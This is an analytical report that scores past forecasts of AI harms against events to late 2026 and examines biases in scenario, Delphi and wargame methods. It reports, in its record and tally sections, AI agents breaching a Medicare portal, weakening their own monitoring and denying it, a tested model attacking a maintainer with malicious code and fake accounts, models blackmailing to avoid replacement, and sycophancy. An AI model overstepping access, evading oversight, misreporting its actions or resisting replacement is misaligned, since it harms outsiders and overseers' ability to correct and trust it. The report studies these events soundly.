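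Each claim below comes with its date and deadline. A claim is a "hit" if the harm, or the ability that would cause it, had publicly appeared by the deadline, or by 5 December 2026 if the deadline is later. It is "partial" if only some of it happened, or if it happened late. "Not yet" means there is no known public case, whether or not the deadline has passed. "Too vague" means no particular event could show whether the claim was right. The choice of claims and the marks are this report's own.

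### The exercises and their deadlines

In August 2016, 25 people met for two days at the US Army academy at West Point to imagine cyber threats in 2026. They included soldiers, academics, someone from the New York police and the X-Men comics writer Chris Claremont. Johnson's *A Widening Attack Plain* sorts the threats in their 14 stories into two groups. In the "War on Reality", attackers feed false data to automated systems that act on it without checking. Something similar had happened in 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report an attack on the White House, which briefly cut the value of US shares by $136 billion. In "Efficiency is Easy to Hack", attackers work out what an automated system is trying to maximise and use that against its owner.

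Johnson and colleagues noticed that the attackers in many stories from the May 2017 workshop prepared slowly and in secret. The researchers asked whether quick cyberattacks would still be possible in a world full of sensors.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors considered technology that was already available or plausible within five years, a period that ended in early 2023. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, gave a looser timeframe of "the next five to ten years" in a statement from the University of Cambridge.

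For *AI-enabled future crime* (2020), Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues at University College London had 31 experts rank 20 crimes that AI might assist over the next 15 years. The experts considered how much harm each crime would do, how profitable and easy it would be, and how hard it would be to stop. A higher rank means that a crime worried them more, not that they thought it was more likely.

Individuals and small teams wrote the other three. In *The MADCOM Future* (2017), Chessen argued that AI would soon produce propaganda tailored to each reader, and described three ways the next decade might go. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He described 2022, then worked out each following year through 2026 by assuming that his description of the previous year was true. He later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario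 from April 2025 in which AI development accelerates until machines far surpass people.

Most of these authors deny making predictions. Johnson writes that "no single future is correct", and Brundage and colleagues say their scenarios are not "definitive forecasts" and that some might prove technically impossible. The marks therefore show whether the harms occurred, and "not yet" does not mean a prediction failed. Chessen went further than the others and called his general picture "highly probable".

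### The record to December 2026

Impersonation fraud has the longest record. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster after a call from someone who sounded like his German boss. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, attributed the voice to AI. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong suspected that an email about a secret payment was a scam, but he sent about $25 million after joining a video call with what appeared to be his colleagues, all of them fakes.

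Attackers have also used AI to do much of the work of hacking. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, choose what to demand and write threatening notes. It also describes someone who sold ransomware but apparently could not have built it without Claude. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude against about 30 targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the model did 80–90% of the work, but also that it hindered the attackers by inventing some passwords that did not work.

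In 2026 the documented failures became more serious. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not find out until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

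Later in October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases, treating ordinary instructions as permission. One of the agents then denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but had no explanation it found satisfactory.

In July 2026, during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute's report, states that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target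 was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful.

### The tally

| Exercise | Claim | Deadline | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 workshop | People need very little expertise to launch a cyberattack | 2026 | A seller of ransomware relied on Claude to build it (2025) | Hit |
| 2016 workshop | Terrorists hijack smart refrigerators to help smuggle in a radioactive bomb | 2025 | No known case | Not yet |
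| 2016 workshop | Hackers make medical robots hurt patients | 2026 | No known case | Not yet |
| 2016 workshop | Someone dies because of a hacked self-driving vehicle | 2026 | No known case | Not yet |
| 2017 workshop | AI searches personal data for people to blackmail | 2027 | AI helped extort organisations, using data stolen from them (2025) | Partial |
| 2017 workshop | Medical AI that people trust gives bad advice | 2027 | Individual cases, but no failure on the scale of the stories | Partial |
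| 2017 workshop | A country secretly uses a civilian AI to run a robot army | 2027 | No known case | Not yet |
| 2017 workshop | Careless use of AI destabilises work, medicine and trust | 2027 | Almost any bad news would fit | Too vague |
| 2017 workshop | Only slow, hidden cyberattacks still work | 2027 | Quick attacks are common | Not yet |
| Brundage and colleagues | Attackers impersonate people with synthetic speech | 2023 | Energy company fraud (2019) | Hit |
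| Brundage and colleagues | Fake videos show leaders saying things they never said | 2023 | A fake President Zelensky told Ukrainian troops to surrender (2022) | Hit |
| Brundage and colleagues | AI writes phishing messages tailored to each victim | 2023 | State-backed groups were using AI for this by 2024 | Partial |
| Brundage and colleagues | AI automates much of the work of hacking | 2023 | Espionage campaign (2025) | Partial |
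| Brundage and colleagues | An assassin hides a bomb in an office cleaning robot | 2023 | No known case | Not yet |
| Chessen | People online cannot tell whether they are talking to a machine | 2027 | In a 2025 experiment, people usually mistook a model for a person | Hit |
| Chessen | Machine-made propaganda swamps human conversation online | 2027 | Such propaganda exists, but its scale is unclear | Partial |
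| UCL ranking | Criminals impersonate people with faked audio and video | 2035 | Arup fraud (2024) | Hit |
| UCL ranking | Criminals tailor phishing with AI | 2035 | Reported by 2024 | Hit |
| UCL ranking | Terrorists use driverless vehicles as weapons | 2035 | No known case | Not yet |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | An AI trained to please users goes wrong in an obvious way, and its developer corrects it | 2024 | OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT (2025) | Partial |
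| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AIs act treacherously in staged tests, and people disagree about what it means | 2025 | Several such experiments | Hit |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into political territories | 2026 | No such split | Not yet |
| *AI 2027* | The leading model is a good hacker | End of 2025 | Espionage campaign (2025) | Hit |
| *AI 2027* | The leading model could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons | End of 2025 | Developers added protections because they could not rule this out | Partial |

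OpenAI and Microsoft reported in February 2024 that North Korean and Iranian groups had used language models to write phishing messages. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a character. In staged tests for Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced.

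Of the 24 claims, eight were hits, seven were partial successes, eight are marked "not yet" and one is too vague. The success rate is 33% counting only hits and 63% counting partial successes fully. Some of the hits overlap, since Brundage and colleagues and the UCL experts both named impersonation.

The subject of a claim seems to have mattered more than who made it. All eight hits involve words, images, voices or computer code. Six of the eight claims marked "not yet" involve physical attacks using robots, vehicles or household appliances. Albright found a similar divide in the 1967 list of inventions, where forecasts about computing and communication did much better than the rest.

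The UCL ranking shows how this can mislead someone deciding what to prepare for. Its experts placed driverless vehicles used as weapons among the crimes of highest concern and cyberattacks that use machine learning in the middle group. Six years later, AI-run cyberattacks are well documented and there is no known attack with a driverless vehicle. The experts may still have been right to worry more about the vehicles, because a rare attack could kill many people.

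Threatcasting has one hit out of nine, compared with four out of eight for the report and the ranking, and three out of seven for the individuals and small teams. This is weak evidence against threatcasting, because its stories contain more details that can turn out wrong, and the two claims from *AI 2027* were about events less than a year away.

### Refrigerators, and flags that came too easily

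The refrigerator story is the hardest to score fairly. In October 2016, two months after the workshop, attackers used Mirai, a network of hundreds of thousands of hijacked cameras and other household devices, to knock Twitter, Netflix and other websites offline. A lenient judge could give the story credit for that, but the story is about a bomb, and the plan needs a faulty radiation scanner, a port worker who will sell information, a hacked supplier, a rented network of refrigerators, and delivery software that puts profitable groceries ahead of spare parts. If each of these had an independent 50% chance of working out, all five would do so only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

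Another story shows how easily a detail can come true by luck. In it, terrorists attack the 34th Summer Olympics in Los Angeles. When the participants met, the city was bidding for the 33rd Games, in 2024, but it later won the 34th, in 2028. The story therefore matches the city to the right Games, though probably nobody at West Point foresaw this, and 2028 is two years after the workshop's horizon.

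The workshop's flags, the warning signs it gave the Army to watch for, matched later events better than its stories did. Four of the listed events happened. The United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement in January 2017 and reversed its net neutrality rules that December. A cyberattack cost the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million in 2017, and a global recession came in 2020. The list also included the abolition of European privacy laws, but the European Union's stricter rules took effect in 2018.

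These flags are very weak evidence of whether AI harms were getting closer. A recession will probably occur in most decades, regardless of what happens with medical robots. Other flags were nearly certain to occur. One group wrote "November 8th, 2016", the date of the next US presidential election. Johnson also lists an election hack, but hackers had already stolen Democratic Party emails, which WikiLeaks published the month before the workshop. According to the discussion notes, one group thought the flags had already happened.

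The warning signs about AI were more useful, but it was harder to judge whether they had occurred. One was a robot or drone that kills without a person deciding to fire, first in war and then in policing. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without an operator had pursued retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not establish that any had killed someone on its own. If a drone did kill this way, people outside the army using it might be unable to tell.

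### Whether only slow attacks would work

Johnson and colleagues only asked a question about slow attacks, so it is a little unfair to mark it as a claim, but a defender who took the suggestion seriously would have prepared for the wrong kind of attack. The British energy company lost money after a phone call, and Arup lost money after an employee joined a video meeting. Anthropic reported that in the espionage campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, a rate human hackers could not have matched.

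Slow attacks also still work. An unknown attacker spent more than two years helping with xz, a free program used in many Linux systems, before hiding a backdoor in it. Accounts that were probably fake had pressed its tired maintainer to accept help. An engineer found the backdoor by chance in March 2024. In a single test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 also combined malicious code with fake accounts that pressured a maintainer. AI may therefore make such attacks faster.

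### The propaganda that did not take over

Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to grow through 2024 and, by 2026, to divide the internet into territories for the Western left, the Western right, China's Communist Party and Putin. He imagined a "Christian Coalition" with its own email, social network and payment system. In Collier's (2026) interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says he "basically missed this".

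He is less sure why. He used to say that governments and companies had been slower to use the technology than he feared, but he now doubts this. Technology companies also became less keen to influence political debate, and Elon Musk bought Twitter, so conservatives had less reason to build their own internet. Collier suggests that models are hard to slant subtly because they learn similar views from similar texts.

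Kokotajlo also says the hidden effect could be as large as he predicted or close to nothing, because the people who run fake accounts do not publish their results. That is true, but it is no defense of the prediction that people would sort themselves into separate internets, because everyone would have noticed if they had.

Chessen's version could still come true by its deadline of September 2027. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models, and that none seemed to have gained a much larger audience by using them. Chessen may have identified the reason in a footnote, where he wrote that much would depend on whether the new tools were worth their cost compared with simple bots and human trolls. In the main text, he gives this much less attention than the fall of several governments over faked videos.

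It would also be hard for all three of his scenarios to be wrong, because almost any future in which propaganda remains a problem would fit one of them. In one, propaganda spreads unchecked. In another, defenders and propagandists keep outdoing each other, and in the third, governments tightly restrict information.

### How the *AI 2027* team marked itself

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. Measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. On one coding benchmark, the predicted score was 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

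The headline figure depends on how the team combined 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, which had mostly kept pace. To stop computing power from dominating the result, the team averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The team's reason is sensible, but a less careful forecaster could choose whichever method gave the best-looking figure.

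An error in a published graph caused a similar problem. Progress in the length of coding tasks AI could complete was 66% as fast as the line on the graph, but 104% as fast as the line the team's model should have produced. Judges therefore have to decide whether the forecast was the published line or the one the model implied.

The team considered the predictions about hacking and help with biological weapons roughly on track. OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised the biological risk levels they assigned to their models. This justifies a partial mark because the companies did so as a precaution.

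The scenario also predicted no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The team calls this a potential counterexample but is unsure how much it counts, because users had provoked some of the behaviour and the prediction excluded deliberate prompting. That exception was already in the original footnotes, but it makes the prediction hard to disprove, since users prompt almost everything a chatbot writes.

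Nobody can yet check the scenario's main claims, because they concern 2027. The timing forecasts behind the scenario moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo then moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An August update from the project moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

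In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's forecasts much earlier. All its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up one company's research. The scenario, which looked about a third too fast in February, therefore looks closer to its authors' expectations again. However, their updated forecast is not evidence that the original was right.

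The reviews of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay have a similar weakness. Collier calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate", but Kokotajlo provides most of the analysis in that review. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the essay could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", but its writer worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo proposed a fairer test in 2021, when he challenged critics to produce a scenario from the same year that was as detailed and more accurate. Without such a scenario, nobody can tell how much of his success another informed forecaster would have matched.

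### From the harms back to the exercises

Checking the exercises' claims against what happened reveals false alarms but not the harms they missed. The table below therefore lists eight harms that occurred and shows whether any of the exercises had named them.

| Harm | Type | Named beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with cloned voices and faked video | Misuse | Yes, by Brundage and colleagues |
| Cyberattacks run largely by AI | Misuse | Yes, by Brundage and colleagues |
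| Faked sexual images of real people | Misuse | Only as part of broader categories |
| Chatbots that invent facts people rely on | Failure | Partly, by the 2017 workshop |
| Unfair decisions by automated systems | Failure | No |
| Chatbots that worsen a user's mental crisis | Failure | No |
| Agents that break into systems or weaken monitoring | Failure | Partly, by *AI 2027* |
| A safety test that leads to an attack on outsiders | Failure | No |

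Faked sexual images were an early and common misuse of AI. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it counted online were pornography made without the subject's consent. Brundage and colleagues include faked videos of state leaders among their scenarios, but not faked sexual images. The 2017 workshop had a similar story about Harriet Downs, the programmer blackmailed with a compromising video, but her video was real and AI was used to find her weakness. Blackmailers can now use AI to fabricate such a video.

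The 2017 participants worried that people trust digital answers too readily. In one of their stories, an AI recommends the wrong drug to a doctor in rural Taiwan for a simple stomach complaint. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and spent three weeks in hospital. The story earns only a partial mark because its doctor suspects that somebody is behind the error, while nobody was behind the errors in these real cases.

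None of the claims covers unfair decisions made with AI systems, although such systems were already in use. Dutch officials, partly using a self-learning risk model, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The exercises also did not foresee how chatbots might affect vulnerable people. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Chessen had described chatbots that detect and exploit emotional weakness, but on behalf of a propagandist. Kokotajlo predicted that a stereotype of lonely men whose only friend is a chatbot would make AI less fashionable.

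*AI 2027* partly anticipated the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring. Its later chapters describe AI systems whose aims differ from their developers' and which deceive the people overseeing them. The agents' behavior looks similar, though OpenAI could not say whether they had any such aim. None of the exercises included a scenario in which an institute testing a model's safety set the model loose on someone else's software.

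### Misuse and failure

The exercises clearly named two of the three misuses but none of the five failures. Much of the difference comes from what the organisers chose to study. Brundage and colleagues left out accidents, unemployment and races between developers, partly because earlier researchers had focused more on unintended harms such as biased algorithms. The UCL experts ranked crimes. An organisation that used only these two documents would have had a fairly good list of attackers' methods but almost nothing on how its own systems might fail.

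Threatcasting participants also kept looking for an enemy, as the 2017 workbook encouraged them to. In one 2016 story, pain-relief robots start causing pain. People first blame the robots, but investigators then trace the fault to a chip that someone had tampered with abroad. But in the Medicare breach, an investigator would have been wrong to assume that a person had ordered the attack.

Kokotajlo did better on failures because he asked what developers would train AI to do and what would follow. In his scenario for 2024, a company rewards its chatbot for long conversations, finds it stalling to keep people talking, and changes the reward. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company said it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. That cause is close to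 the one Kokotajlo described, though the details differ.

He expected such faults to still be easy to spot in 2024, with no "clever deceptions" of people. By 2026, one of OpenAI's agents had falsely denied weakening its monitoring. This incident falls outside his forecast for 2024, but it shows how quickly a reassuring description of failures can go out of date.

### Naming and timing

The exercises predicted which harms would occur better than they predicted when. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents believed attackers would use AI within 12 months. The table compares this and other expectations with the nearest documented event. The last two events are not harms, but are included to check the same forecaster's timing.

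| Event | Expected | Documented | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI (Black Hat survey) | By mid-2018 | March 2019 | Under a year late |
| AI writes tailored phishing messages (Brundage and colleagues) | By early 2023 | February 2024 | One year late |
| AI does most of the work in a hacking campaign (Brundage and colleagues) | By early 2023 | September 2025 | Two and a half years late |
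| An AI trained to please users goes wrong (Kokotajlo) | 2024 | April 2025 | A few months late |
| The US restricts China's access to chips (Kokotajlo) | 2024 | October 2022 | About two years early |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts (Kokotajlo) | 2025 | 2022 | About three years early |

The harms in this small sample all came late, but criminals and spies hide their work, so some may have begun well before anyone reported them. The score also depends on the deadline. With Ó hÉigeartaigh's ten-year limit, the phishing and hacking claims would both have been hits, giving Brundage and colleagues four out of five instead of two.

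A long window is also little help to a reader deciding what to do first. If the imaginary bank had read the report when it came out in February 2018, it would have found cloned voices and automated hacking listed with the same five-year horizon. The voice fraud against the energy company came 13 months after publication, and the espionage campaign came seven and a half years after.

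## The biases of each method and what reduces them

Some of the errors in these exercises are easy to correct. For example, the 2017 threatcasting workbook had no option for a harm without an adversary, and an organiser could quickly add one. Other errors may come from the way people react to stories, groups and games. If so, they will recur however carefully someone runs the exercise. Researchers have tested a few of the proposed remedies in experiments, but others are supported only by common sense.

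### Why detailed stories seem likely

Adding details to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true. Suppose a threatcasting group writes that a gang bribes a call-centre worker at the imaginary bank, clones her manager's voice, persuades a colleague to lift the transfer cap and gets the money abroad before anyone notices. If each of the four steps has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 6% (0.5⁴). A manager reading the story who finds every step believable may estimate a much higher chance.

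People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events both happening to be more probable than one of them happening. That can never be right, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens), and P(B if A happens) cannot be more than 1.

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people for the fallacy at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance of an event in 1983, and another estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause. The table shows the average estimates (geometric means).

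| Event in 1983 | Event alone | Cause added | Event and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |

The forecasters rated an invasion together with a diplomatic break as more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break with or without an invasion, even though the second includes every case of the first. In his essay *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that futurists' long, plausible histories could mislead people in the same way. Threatcasting seems especially prone to this error because groups deliberately invent details about the victim in their scenario, including a home, a family and a job.

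The forecasters have a partial defence. Neither group saw the other's question, so the question about Poland may have alerted its readers to a danger that the other group had not considered. If so, the lower estimate was the mistake, and the added detail helped correct it. The experiment does not show which group was closer to the truth.

### Probabilities that add up to 158%

Philip Tetlock tested scenarios more directly in his 2005 study. He had experts work through possible futures for Canada, which then seemed at risk of breaking up, and for Japan's economy. *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, reports that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so their forecasts became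 less accurate as well as inconsistent.

In *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book of the same name, LeCompte adds that the effect was larger for specialists than for people from other fields, larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and larger for more detailed scenarios. Open-minded experts, who usually forecast best, were the most affected. This is a problem for workshops on AI harms, whose organizers will probably invite open-minded specialists and ask them to imagine change in detail. However, LeCompte describes the evidence that scenarios reduce accuracy as limited.

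Scaling the figures so that they add up to 100% does not solve the problem. Suppose a manager at the bank starts with a 10% chance of a mass theft and a 90% chance of none. After reading three stories, she gives 12% to a theft with a downloadable model, 10% to one with an insider's help and 8% to one with a stolen model, but lowers "no theft" only to 85%. The total is 115%. Dividing each figure by 1.15 brings the total to 100%, but reading the stories alone has still raised her estimate of the chance of a theft from 10% to 26%.

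A manager who has to decide how much to spend will form some idea of how likely each future is just after reading about it, even if the scenario planners did not ask for probabilities. GO-Science's 2024 scenarios for AI included no largely benign future, so readers had several detailed accounts of trouble and no equally detailed account of AI going well.

### The opposite error

People who use stories say that stories correct a different mistake, ignoring whatever seems unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman partly agreed. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, and objected mainly to using them to estimate probabilities. The recent record on AI also supports using stories. The superforecasters of 2022 badly underestimated AI progress, and a good story about how fast it might go could have made them less sure of their forecasts.

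Both errors can occur in the same exercise. Suppose there are ten dull ways to rob the bank, each with an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A team that writes one gripping story may overrate the chance of that theft and still underrate the chance of any theft. Writing ten shorter stories would help with the second error, though Tetlock's results suggest the team might then overrate all ten.

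Rewording the question can remove much of the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second question. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made the error, and 11% made it when they first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. According to *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that asking for frequencies can make many such biases disappear.

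For simple questions, most of the error seems to come from how the question is asked. The bank could use the same method by asking, "Of 100 banks like ours, how many will have a call-centre worker who takes a bribe?" and then how many of those will go on to lose money. But people can picture 100 men of various ages more easily than 100 versions of the year 2029, so the method may work less well for new AI harms.

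The Good Judgment Project also tested a remedy for Tetlock's problem. Its scenario training improved forecasts, but by less than training in probability did. In the scenario training, volunteers were also warned not to overpredict change or let the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100%. Mellers and colleagues did not test the training without these warnings, so the warnings may account for much of the improvement.

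A stricter remedy is to have one group write the stories and another estimate the probabilities, ideally before reading them. The estimators would need a list of the events, such as "a fraudster gets past the telephone check", without the characters or dialogue. This should reduce the bias if vividness causes it, but no published trial seems to have tested it with threatcasting.

### Who sits on a Delphi panel

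The choice of panel can decide the result of a Delphi study before anyone answers a question. Steinmüller, a German futurist, explains in a set of slides how to rig a study by inviting only experts whose opinions are already known and offering rewards that appeal to only some of them. Another of his tricks is to combine two claims in one question. His example is that Germans will be much healthier in 2030 because a universal basic income lets them eat well. A panellist who expects better health for some other reason has no good way to answer.

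An organiser can choose a biased panel by accident. Virologists and superforecasters both overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial, but the virologists' forecast was 2.5 times as high as the superforecasters'.

The virologists' error fits a common complaint that specialists are too optimistic about what people can achieve in their own field. Contributors to the 1969 Delphi study were also too optimistic, and LeCompte reports that Tetlock's specialists overestimated the chance of change by more than non-specialists did. But in 2022, experts underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by less than superforecasters did. Automatically discounting the specialists' estimates would have made that forecast worse. Adding a separate panel of outsiders is safer because it reveals disagreement without assuming which group is right.

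Experts also tend to expect what they want. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) found that panellists in six Delphi studies rated desirable events as too likely and undesirable ones as not likely enough. This bias would make estimates for a list of harms too low. A panel of people who volunteered because they worry about AI might err the other way, and nobody knows which effect is larger. A facilitator can ask panellists how much they want each outcome, then check whether they assign higher probabilities to the ones they prefer. This would reveal the bias but not the correct probabilities.

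Dropouts may change a panel between rounds. In the MIT-led study of AI risks, about a fifth of the experts did not complete all three rounds. The OTexts forecasting textbook points out that a slow study may lose its panel's interest. If the people who leave are mostly dissenters, agreement will grow even though nobody has changed their mind. If Expert E had left the bank's panel on voice cloning after the first round, the highest remaining first-round answer would have been 20% instead of 40%, and the median would have fallen from 10% to 7.5%. There seems to be no good study of how much dropouts distort real panels. Publishing the leavers' first answers next to everyone else's would take almost no effort.

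### The pull of the majority

In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba compared a large panel's answers to Japan's tenth national survey before and after the experts saw the group's results. The median predicted date changed for about 20% of topics, usually moving two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed for about half of the topics, to around five years. The largest changes were in answers about distant dates and the use of technologies in society.

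The later dates the experts gave when asked again could be more accurate, since many earlier panels had been over-optimistic, or the experts could simply have copied one another. Nobody can tell which until the dates arrive. The survey's organisers based their main analysis on the first answers to keep the variety of opinion. This is a sensible precaution for a risk panel, because a single unusual answer may be an important warning.

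The usual advice for reducing conformity is to collect independent estimates first, then share reasons instead of averages. The Good Judgment Project came close to testing this. In its first year, researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to work in teams that could exchange reasons and criticism. The table shows their Brier scores in the last week of each question, on a scale from 0 to 2.

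| What forecasters could see | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from others | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Other people's numbers | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Teammates' reasons and criticism | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Numbers alone barely helped untrained people, while teams did much better. This supports the advice, but other differences may explain part of the result. The teams also learned how to criticise one another constructively, and their members could share news and encouragement. A later reanalysis found smaller effects for teams. The scores also measure individuals, so an average of fully independent forecasts might still do well, since some of the individuals' errors would cancel out.

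The bank's Expert E had to keep her reasons confidential, so an instruction to share reasons would not have helped her. The facilitator could have let her submit the evidence privately, or at least reported that one panellist's estimate was based on confidential information.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

A wargame's result depends heavily on the people who run it. The best-documented case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a three-week American military exercise that cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. It was set in 2007 and was meant to test new ideas about winning wars quickly with better information and technology. Zenko (2015) reconstructs the exercise in *Millennium Challenge* from the official report and interviews with most of the senior officials involved.

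Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red team, which resembled Iraq or Iran. The blue team, playing the United States, sent him an ultimatum that included a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack, so he struck first with speedboats full of explosives and missiles launched from land, aircraft and commercial ships. The simulated attack sank 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier. Van Riper said it took five or ten minutes.

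General Buck Kernan, whose command ran the exercise, had said beforehand that the red team could win. With real troops waiting to practise a landing in a window of only 36 hours, he told the control team to refloat the ships. The control team later barred the red team from firing on transport aircraft and ordered it to put its air defences in the open, where the blue team could destroy them. When Van Riper complained, Kernan told him, "You are playing out of character." Van Riper stepped down as the red team's commander six days into the exercise.

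Van Riper's own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), lists many smaller interventions. The control team counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them major warships, based on the "minimal ships needed" for the blue team to continue. For a time, the rules let blue ground forces, but not red ones, start a fight at night. The control team also refused to let terrorists shoot down an American transport aircraft, because the computer running the deployment plan lacked the memory to handle a change. The report remained secret for more than two decades, though a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) had requested it in 2013.

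Van Riper was not a neutral witness, because he already distrusted the ideas under test and set out to beat them. He also conceded in his report that a fault in the simulation had left some American missiles unable to shoot down air-launched ones, although correcting it saved only one ship. Senior officials denied that anyone had rigged the exercise, but the command's own 752-page report supported Van Riper's main point. It stated that "the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a blue victory.

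Refloating the ships was a reasonable way to give the troops their training, but officials were wrong to treat what followed as evidence that the new concepts worked. They told the press that the exercise had validated every major one. The command had developed the concepts, so it had an interest in finding that they worked. An AI company that runs a game to test its own safety plan has a similar interest in finding that the plan works.

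Rank can distort a game even if nobody orders a change. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers tested their plan in a war game and lost several aircraft carriers in it. The umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2002), and Japan then lost the real battle.

Anderson and Dilegge (2015) write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that teachers have used Millennium Challenge for over a decade as an example of how not to run a game. Anderson had been on the red team. The case also shows a limit of bringing in outside players, a popular remedy. Van Riper was an outsider and found a serious weakness within days, but the control team could overrule him. An outside player therefore needs an umpire who does not report to the sponsor. Organisers should also record the original result before changing anything, so that readers can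 see both the original and revised results. These remedies are plausible, but the evidence for them consists of notorious failures, not trials comparing games with and without them.

### When the rules choose the ending

Designers can influence a game long before an umpire steps in. In a 2001 exercise, the control team told Van Riper that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the blue commander never knew where they were. The designers had assumed future sensors would find them.

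A player's account of two tabletop exercises from the AI Futures Project describes a more open use of assumptions. In the first game, the US government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the worried and competent government was China's, which had less computing power and influence than the United States and nothing to offer an American government unwilling to compromise. That game also started only about nine months before AI far surpassed people, and the AIs won easily.

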